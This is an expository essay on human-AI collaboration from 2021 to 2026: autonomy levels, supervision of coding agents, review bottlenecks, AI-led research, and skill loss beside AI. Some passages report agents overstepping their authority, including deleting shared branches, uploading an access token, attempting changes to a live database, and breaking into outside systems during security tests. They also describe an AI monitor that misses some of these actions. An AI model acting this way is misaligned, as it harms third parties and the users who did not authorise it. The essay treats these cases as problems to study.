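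Judges' confidence may also be a better guide to their accuracy when they can check the evidence. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, 94% of the verdicts that people gave with at least 75% confidence were right. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, where the judges had no verified quotes, 74% of verdicts at that level of confidence were right. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the quotes may not account for the whole difference.

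Using several judges helps if they do not simply copy one another. When three copies of the same AI model discussed a debate, a judge outnumbered by the others gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. With three different models, an outnumbered judge gave up a right answer 18.7% of the time and a wrong one 25.8% of the time. When people voted separately and their votes were combined, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate in groups did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

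## 2021 to 2026: from code suggestions to delegated tasks

In 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot, a tool that suggested the next lines of code as programmers typed. They could accept a suggestion with one key or ignore it. By 2026, they could describe a whole feature to an agent, an AI system that takes actions such as editing files and running commands, and come back to a finished change. Their work had moved from writing code towards choosing tasks and judging the results. This shift is unusually well documented because programming tools record who changed what and when.

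### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user, whereas older automation scales listed what the computer does. They apply all five levels to the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and to the same agent, with its model and tools unchanged.

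| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches, summarises pages and completes code on request | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, does some tasks and can take over any of the agent's |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for advice along the way | Gives feedback and preferences, but cannot take over |
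| 4. Approver | Makes most choices itself and stops only when it needs a password or a sign-off | Removes obstacles and approves important actions |
| 5. Observer | Works around every obstacle and delivers the report | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

From level 3 onwards, the agent has most of the initiative. At level 3, it asks the user what kind of report she wants. At level 4, it has already chosen a short document with bullet points and only asks her to confirm. Confirming is quicker, but it is also easier to do without thinking, and Feng and colleagues warn of "meaningless rubber stamping" at this level.

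A user acting as an operator has to be able to plan the work, while a consultant mainly has to know the subject or her own preferences. An observer needs neither on an ordinary day, but she has to recognise when to use the off switch.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, making a very capable agent consult its user before every action or letting a weak one run unsupervised on a simple task. The researchers consider level 1 suitable for high-stakes expert work and level 4 for work with many minor decisions. Level 5 might be justified where the agent cannot affect the outside world, or where the material is so complex that a user would only add mistakes.

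However, their proposed test of autonomy measures how much help an agent needs, which is closer to capability than to autonomy. The test starts by running an agent without help and adds user involvement until the agent succeeds often enough. An agent that succeeds alone therefore counts as level 5, even if its developers built it to consult people.

The original Copilot was a level 1 tool. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has no fixed level, because the user can change how closely she supervises it. By default, it asks her before it runs a command or changes a file. She can switch these requests off, but she can still interrupt the agent at any time, so she has more control than an observer.

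### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined the length of Claude Code's turns, the stretches it works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from 25 minutes in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes by January 2026. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

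The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. Anthropic infers from this that people could already have given its models more freedom than they did. Users may have needed time to trust the agent or to find larger tasks for it.

New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they seldom need to interrupt. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversaw the agent, but by watching it and stepping in when necessary rather than approving each action.

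That is plausible, but the experienced users may have differed from other users from the start. The approval data covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by early 2026 had averaged roughly five a day or more. These heavy users may also have had harder tasks, which would give them more reason to interrupt.

The agent also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), so they still had knowledge the agent lacked. These figures do not show whether the agent asked at the right moments.

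Businesses that built their own agents on Anthropic's models supervised difficult work less closely than easy work. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they didn't.

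### Approval fatigue

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A careful user would accept most requests if most were harmless, so the 93% figure does not prove that users are careless. But a long run of harmless requests makes it hard to stay alert for the rare dangerous one, a difficulty Bainbridge's plant operators also had. If one request in 200 is dangerous and a programmer answers 50 a day, she meets a dangerous one about every four working days.

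Some of the dangerous actions came from agents that went too far in trying to complete a task. In internal incidents at Anthropic, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and a third attempted changes to a live database. The users had not intended to authorise any of these actions.

Anthropic responded by having a second AI, instead of the user, judge the riskier requests. In tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had exceeded its authority. With so few examples, the true miss rate could be between about 10% and 30%. Anthropic recommends the system to people who would otherwise turn approvals off, but not as a substitute for careful human review of important infrastructure.

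### Who makes which decisions

A larger study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and judged who had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

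This resembles how a client and a lawyer divide decisions. But Claude also made about 30% of the planning decisions, and counting decisions gives a minor choice of approach the same weight as a decision about what the program is for.

The study also rated how well each user understood the task. An accountant who has never programmed in Python counts as an expert if she can tell Claude exactly which accounting rules a Python script must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice.

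| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Sessions abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Sessions counted as verified successes only if there was firm evidence, such as passing tests, so many of the others may also have succeeded. Most of the benefit of expertise came from moving beyond novice level, and experts did only slightly better than intermediate users.

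Working in software made less difference. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%. A person who writes much worse code than the AI, or none at all, can therefore still direct it if she understands the problem the code is meant to solve.

Anthropic was measuring its own product, and its own models rated both expertise and success. It checked some of the classifications against automatic records, which confirmed, for example, that code had changed in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code.

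The two ratings are also partly linked by design. The expertise rating took into account what users asked Claude to verify, and passing tests counted towards verified success. A user who asked for tests could therefore score higher on both, even if her code was no better. The gap in partial success is better evidence that expertise helped, because that measure did not require tests or similar proof.

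### Did AI make developers faster?

Success rates do not show whether people would have done better without the agent. In an early experiment with code completion, programmers using AI wrote a basic web server 56% faster than those without it. The task was small and standard, it had automatic tests, and AI models' training data probably included many similar programs.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of AI use in real work, run for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on large software projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. A virtual coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task.

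| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. These developers knew their projects very well, and the projects had strict standards, so the AI of early 2025 was probably the weaker partner. The most lasting result may be that, even after finishing the work, the developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

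METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say they distrust these figures because more developers than before refused to take part, not wanting to work without AI.

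Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR (2026) that they had left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks hides the largest time savings, so METR thinks the real speedup was probably greater than the trial showed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. Some developers could not say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

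A newer pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. This is evidence from one task that a better model makes the pair faster, but it cannot show augmentation because nobody worked without AI.

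### Review becomes the bottleneck

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code, which colleagues can review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

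By April 2026, the average active developer at the company He and colleagues studied was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. AI may not account for all of that growth. After comparing developers with their own earlier output and removing changes common to the whole company, the researchers estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. Developers chose when to adopt AI, which may have biased this estimate, and two alternative methods gave smaller and less certain ones.

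The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. AI took over much of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review and approved the rest without it.

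In Aghion and Tirole's model, a reviewer loses effective authority to the proposer when she receives more proposals than she can study. Suppose she can properly study 20 a month. The probability *E* that she is informed about any one proposal is 0.8 if she receives 25 and 0.4 if she receives 50. If the proposer always knows enough to choose, the share of decisions the proposer effectively controls, 1 − *E*, rises from 20% to 60%.

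The share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence that quality did not drop suddenly. Slower damage could still have gone unnoticed, since these measures don't detect code that works but is hard to maintain. Careful human review might have caught some of that code.

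Automatic tests do not fully replace such review. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR asked four maintainers of established software projects to judge 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, some of which had not fixed the problem at all. The maintainers approved only 68% of human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and METR adjusted its figures for this strictness. The newest models in the study were from 2025, so current ones may do better.

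Other projects are under similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review.

The records of prominent AI developers are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in their public code, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. For the heaviest users of automation, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before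 agents were in use, so AI cannot explain all of the difference.

Developers disagree about the remedy. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the obstacle to faster development and another that wants people to remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Teams that drop human review need another way to find the faults that tests miss. Keeping people accountable at every step is hard to sustain if they approve most changes without comment.

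### How much AI research does AI lead?

Much AI research is programming, so the same change has reached the companies that build the models. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Humans still supervise the work Claude leads, which Anthropic labels AL4. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the share doesn't show how well Claude did the work.

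Outsiders have struggled to check such claims. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot fully check the reasoning behind them. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

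Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a small study by Kirgis and colleagues from July 2026, reports less favorable results than Anthropic's index. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish a general limit, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. Still, the study tested whether specialists in the subject would accept the work, which the index does not.

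People may continue to choose research questions for longer than they continue to carry out the research. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) thinks people are still better than AI at identifying questions "that are important rather than merely tractable". The study by Kirgis and colleagues did not test this because people supplied the questions.

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also went well beyond what anyone had authorised, breaking into the systems of outside organisations during security tests. Both companies paused some of their training or testing, and OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Both companies therefore restricted some of their most capable systems, which supports Feng and colleagues' view that greater capability need not bring greater autonomy.

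## What people learn and forget beside a stronger AI

Directing or checking an AI's work takes skill that people used to gain by doing the work themselves. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators lose skills when automation leaves them no chance to practise. But a stronger AI can also show people good ideas they would not have found alone. Researchers have found evidence of both effects.

### Go players after AlphaGo

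In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at the board game Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines how human play changed, using more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate the chance of winning after each move, and compared this with the chance after KataGo's own choice.

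The quality of professional Go play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017. Professionals normally play without AI, so the improvement was in their own skill.

Shin and colleagues found that memorising the programs' favourite openings could not explain all of the players' improvement. The human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of the total, also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had left all previously recorded sequences by move 21. Players also replied better when their opponent had just made a move that KataGo would not have chosen.

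Players also began to try new moves earlier in the game. On the study's quality index, the first new move in a game was 0.61 points worse than a familiar move before AlphaGo, but only 0.09 points worse afterwards.

The study compares play before and after 2016 without a control group, so something else could have contributed. The programs are still the most likely cause, because the rise was sudden and followed 66 nearly flat years. The game records do not show how players studied with the programs.

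### Chess ideas from inside AlphaZero

Go players had to work out for themselves why a program preferred a move. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from a chess program's neural network and teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into thousands of numbers. The researchers started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for a weighted sum of the numbers that was higher at every step of the preferred continuation than in the rejected ones, or lower if the plan was to avoid something. They set as many weights as possible to zero to leave out irrelevant numbers. Each set of weights was a candidate concept.

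The researchers then checked whether another AI could learn each candidate concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, and trained it on some of those positions. If the concept was teachable, this training should help it with the remaining positions more than training on random positions would. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

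They also checked whether each concept was new to people, keeping it only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, without any explanation in words, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

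| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opposing king, then retreated the bishop. The weakness made a queen sacrifice work a few moves later. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to the retreat square without first provoking the pawn move. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

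All the grandmasters saw AlphaZero's continuations before they attempted the second set, so the study cannot separate learning the concepts from learning to expect strange moves. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random, which makes it less likely that the second set was easier. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the second set but then chose another.

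Even after being taught, some of the world's best players missed more than half of the puzzles. People can therefore learn from a stronger AI and still be far from able to check its work.

### Students who practised with GPT-4

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial of GPT-4 in school mathematics, found that AI could also get in the way of learning. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised without AI, some with an ordinary chatbot, and some with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer.

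The table uses the results in KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, scaled so that students who practised without AI score 100.

| Practice with | Practice problems solved | Score on a later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 227 | About 100 |

The hints prevented the harm, but students who had them learned no more than those who worked alone, despite solving more than twice as many practice problems. Success with an AI's help is therefore poor evidence of what a person can do without it. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned.

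*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies repeatedly find that people perform better with AI but show flat or lower skill without it, depending on how they use the AI. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Records of everyday AI use could not settle that question, because they show what people produce with AI and not what they have learned.

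### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. All of them could search the web, and half could also ask GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

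The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find and diagnose errors. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and so had more practice at fixing them.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

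| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
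| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny. People also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The table still suggests that people can let an AI write the code and learn from it, if they then try to understand it.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke questions whether the trial proves that AI makes people slower and less able. Caution about speed is reasonable, because nine participants retyped the AI's code by hand and took about as long as the group without AI, while the nine who pasted it were the fastest. But those who retyped and those who pasted had similar quiz scores, so retyping does not explain the gap in learning.

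The trial covered about an hour of learning, and the participants did not need Trio for their jobs. In a smaller pilot with 20 people, participants with AI also scored lower on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to have a larger effect than a chatbot because agents require less of the person, but they did not test any agents.

### Did endoscopists lose their skill?

The students and programmers failed to gain a new skill, which is different from losing an old one. The main evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect these growths. The Hospitalist reports that each had already done more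 than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study included only colonoscopies done without AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

AI may not have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so a heavier workload could be responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The drop was also larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. Chance could produce the same pattern, because an unusually good three months is often followed by a more ordinary three.

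A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find a lasting loss of skill. Thirteen endoscopists worked without AI, then with a detection system called GI Genius, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm across 5,013 colonoscopies.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
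|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced endoscopists seem to have kept some of their gain, but this apparent gain disappeared when the analysis adjusted for who did each procedure. Three of them did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase and had low detection rates. Among the experienced endoscopists, the results make a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely but do not rule out a smaller one.

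Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when the study measured their unaided work, but the Norwegian ones had stopped. Any loss might therefore be temporary. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied much on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without.

### Answering first, feedback and the purpose of the AI

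The table compares the conditions in these studies.

| Study | Own answer before the AI's? | Feedback | Purpose of the AI | Later skill without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go professionals | Not recorded | Game results; AI analysis available | Win games | Better |
| Chess grandmasters | Yes | AlphaZero's continuation | Win games; researchers adapted it to teach | Better |
| Students, ordinary chatbot | Not required | Answers on request | Give answers | Worse |
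| Students, hints | Yes, with hints | Hints | Teach | Same |
| Programmers | Not required | Errors when running code | Finish the task | Worse |
| Endoscopists, Poland | No | Little on missed growths | Help during the procedure | Worse |
| Endoscopists, Norway | No | Little on missed growths | Help during the procedure | No clear change |

Only the school and programming trials assigned AI use at random, so only they support firm causal claims, and only about short periods of learning. Both chatbots in the school trial used GPT-4, but the harm largely disappeared with the one that didn't give answers. This is the best evidence that the design of the AI matters.

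Expert players improved when they had to find their own moves and could then compare them with a stronger program's. Feedback alone does not seem to have been enough, because the programmers with AI could see whether their code worked and still learned less. The players also had a strong reason to learn, since they would have to compete without the program. An employee who expects to always have the AI has less reason to make the effort.

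### Practice for people who rarely step in

The programming trial is the most worrying for people whose job is to step in on the rare occasions when the AI is wrong, because the skill that suffered most was finding errors. They also get little practice at it, because a very accurate AI makes few errors.

To stay in practice, a supervisor could solve 40 randomly chosen cases each month before seeing the AI's answers, then compare both sets of answers and look into the differences. The supervisor could keep the AI's answers unless there was a good reason to change them, so the practice would take time without making the results less accurate. None of these studies tested this arrangement at work, but the grandmasters followed the same sequence.

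Employers would also need to test people without AI, because good assisted work can hide a lack of skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had reached elite contests that ban AI. The paper suggests that qualifying for these contests filters out people who use AI as a substitute for practice. The study is observational, so the elite users may have differed in other ways.

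Everyday results are too noisy to test one person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop like the one in Poland, a hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from the same doctor in each period. Test cases with known faults are more efficient because every case contains something to find. About 80 cases in each period would be enough to detect a fall from 80% of faults caught to 60%.

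## Who should lead when the AI is more able

A person who steps in only when an AI makes a mistake still has to follow its work closely enough to notice. *Human Tool* proposes that the AI run the work and call on the person when it needs something, much as it would a search engine. The AI then takes the initiative, but the person remains the principal, because the result still has to suit them.

The AI splits the job into steps and marks each one as its own or as needing the person. A step may need the person's capabilities, such as creative judgment or the ability to act in the physical world; information, such as private facts and preferences; or authority, meaning permission or a decision for which a person should take responsibility. Users first answer eight questions about themselves. One sample profile describes a traveller who leaves most choices to the AI, makes major decisions herself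 and shares as little personal information as possible.

The trial involved 32 people aged 21 to 35. Half planned trips, such as three days from Las Vegas to Santa Maria for four people on a $3,700 budget, and half outlined stories. Each person did two similar 15-minute tasks, one with the AI leading and one with an ordinary chat assistant that waited for instructions. Both versions used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

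| | Person leads | AI leads | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of travel plans | 72.7% | 86.7% | 0.003 |
| Story score from a language model | 58.6 | 68.4 | 0.006 |
| Story comparisons won, judged by people | 37% | 61% | 0.003 |
| Mental effort, stories (lower is easier) | 87.9 | 70.6 | 0.016 |
| Usability, travel (out of 100) | 58.2 | 70.9 | 0.014 |
| Usability, stories (out of 100) | 60.2 | 79.8 | below 0.001 |

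Mental effort also fell in travel planning, but that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.080).

These large gains may not come from the change of leader. The AI-led version also had instructions to work step by step, ask about preferences, encourage the user and make light jokes. An assistant that asked better questions might have done as well with the person in charge. With only 16 people per task, the size of each gain is uncertain, and the paper reports only significant results. Nobody tested GPT-4o or the participants working alone, so the trial can't show augmentation or synergy. Some participants also felt "carried along" by the guidance.

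Other evidence suggests that an AI can be better than people at dividing up work. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), people shared classification tasks with a more accurate AI. Together they beat the AI alone when the AI chose which cases to delegate, but not when people did. Fügener and colleagues found that people misjudged their own ability and so delegated the wrong cases. This is also a problem for *Human Tool*, whose profiles rely on people's descriptions of their own skills. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) describes another experiment in which delegation by an AI improved performance and satisfaction, whether or not people knew the AI was delegating.

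### From crowd work to an AI shop manager

Programs have sent tasks to people for years, an approach researchers call human computation. In VizWiz, a 2010 system, a blind person photographed something and asked a question about it, and online workers answered within minutes. Developers usually fixed the steps in such systems in advance, whereas a language model can choose during the work which questions to send people and when.

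In algorithmic management, software directs employees or contractors. A ride-hailing app, for example, assigns trips to drivers and tracks their ratings. The app serves the company that runs it, so the driver is not the app's principal and can't assume that its next instruction is good for him. A traveller, by contrast, can expect an AI's question about her budget to lead to a better trip.

According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. The title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests that not all of its decisions were good.

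Fortune (2026) reports that the shop's two full-time workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. Luna spent months giving one worker warnings and arranging extra training, and recommended dismissal only after being reminded of its own rules. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A co-founder thought a human manager would have dismissed the worker much sooner, and The Next Web treats the delay as a weakness. One dismissal can't show whether AI managers are generally more lenient.

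### Where AI leadership did worse

Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, ran 20 experiments with 737 people. In the main ones, an instructor looked at a picture of an animal and described how to improve a computer drawing of it. GPT-5 wrote the code for a new drawing, and a selector kept either the new drawing or the previous one. After 15 rounds, other people rated how closely the drawings matched the picture.

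The drawings were about equally good after the first round. In later rounds, they generally improved when people were the instructors and selectors, but got worse when GPT-5 filled both roles. The table shows the average ratings near the end. The ratings for all-human and all-AI leadership are calculated from the differences reported in the paper.

| Instructor | Selector | Rating |
|---|---|---|
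| Person | Person | 2.70 |
| Person | GPT-5 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5 | Person | 2.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 1.68 |

GPT-5 could take over the selecting with no measurable loss, but not the instructing. The better arrangement here was for a person to propose changes and the AI to choose whether to keep them. This is the reverse of many workplaces, where the AI proposes and a person approves.

GPT-5's instructions averaged 755 words and people's averaged 18, but limiting GPT-5 to between 10 and 30 words did not help. GPT-5 tended to describe the picture in detail, while people said what to change. Even when people took a random 75% of the turns and GPT-5 took the rest, the rating was only 2.23.

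Claude Opus 4.5, a better model, scored 2.25 in both roles, closing more than half of the gap between GPT-5 and people. All the models were from 2025, so newer ones may lead better. People also had an advantage because the aim was to produce something that looked right to other people.

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, found that letting the AI lead can improve the result but make something else worse. They asked 486 people to think of new uses for car parts. In one version, GPT-4.1 rewrote a short idea from the participant. In another, it offered analogies and asked questions, and the participant developed the idea.

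Staff from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated people's ideas higher when an AI rewrote them or asked questions than when people worked alone. Rewriting improved ratings by 0.55 standard deviations and questions by 0.36, a difference that could be due to chance. But the rewritten ideas were more alike, and participants felt less ownership of them. In a sample of 20 conversations, 90% of participants accepted the AI's rewrite without adding anything. The questions avoided these problems but took more mental effort.

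Maier and colleagues call the version in which the AI asks questions "human-led", although the AI decides what to ask next and so has much of the initiative, as in *Human Tool*. An AI can therefore organise the work and still leave the ideas to the person.

AI managers also have trouble with larger projects. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025), GPT-5 assigned tasks to human and AI workers. On projects such as marketing campaigns, it completed far more of the goals when it assigned all the tasks at the start than when it chose each action as it went. Work that depended on human tasks was also delayed until people finished them.

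### Four answers

Ben Shneiderman, who defended direct control in the 1990s, thinks people should lead however capable AI becomes. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes his argument that automation and human control are separate dimensions, so designers can provide high levels of both. A navigation system, for example, works out the whole route, but the driver chooses the destination and can ignore any turn. If he is right, people can lead without reducing performance much. Gao and colleagues would let a very capable AI change its operational goals, but they want people to define the fundamental goals and make the critical decisions.

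Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, argues that AI should serve people and remain under their control, which is a reason for humans to lead however able the AI is. But Xu also relies on the limits of current AI, including a claim that machine learning cannot predict future events. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Kickstarter study, in which language models predicted fundraising results better than managers did. The part of Xu's argument that depends on such limits weakens as AI improves.

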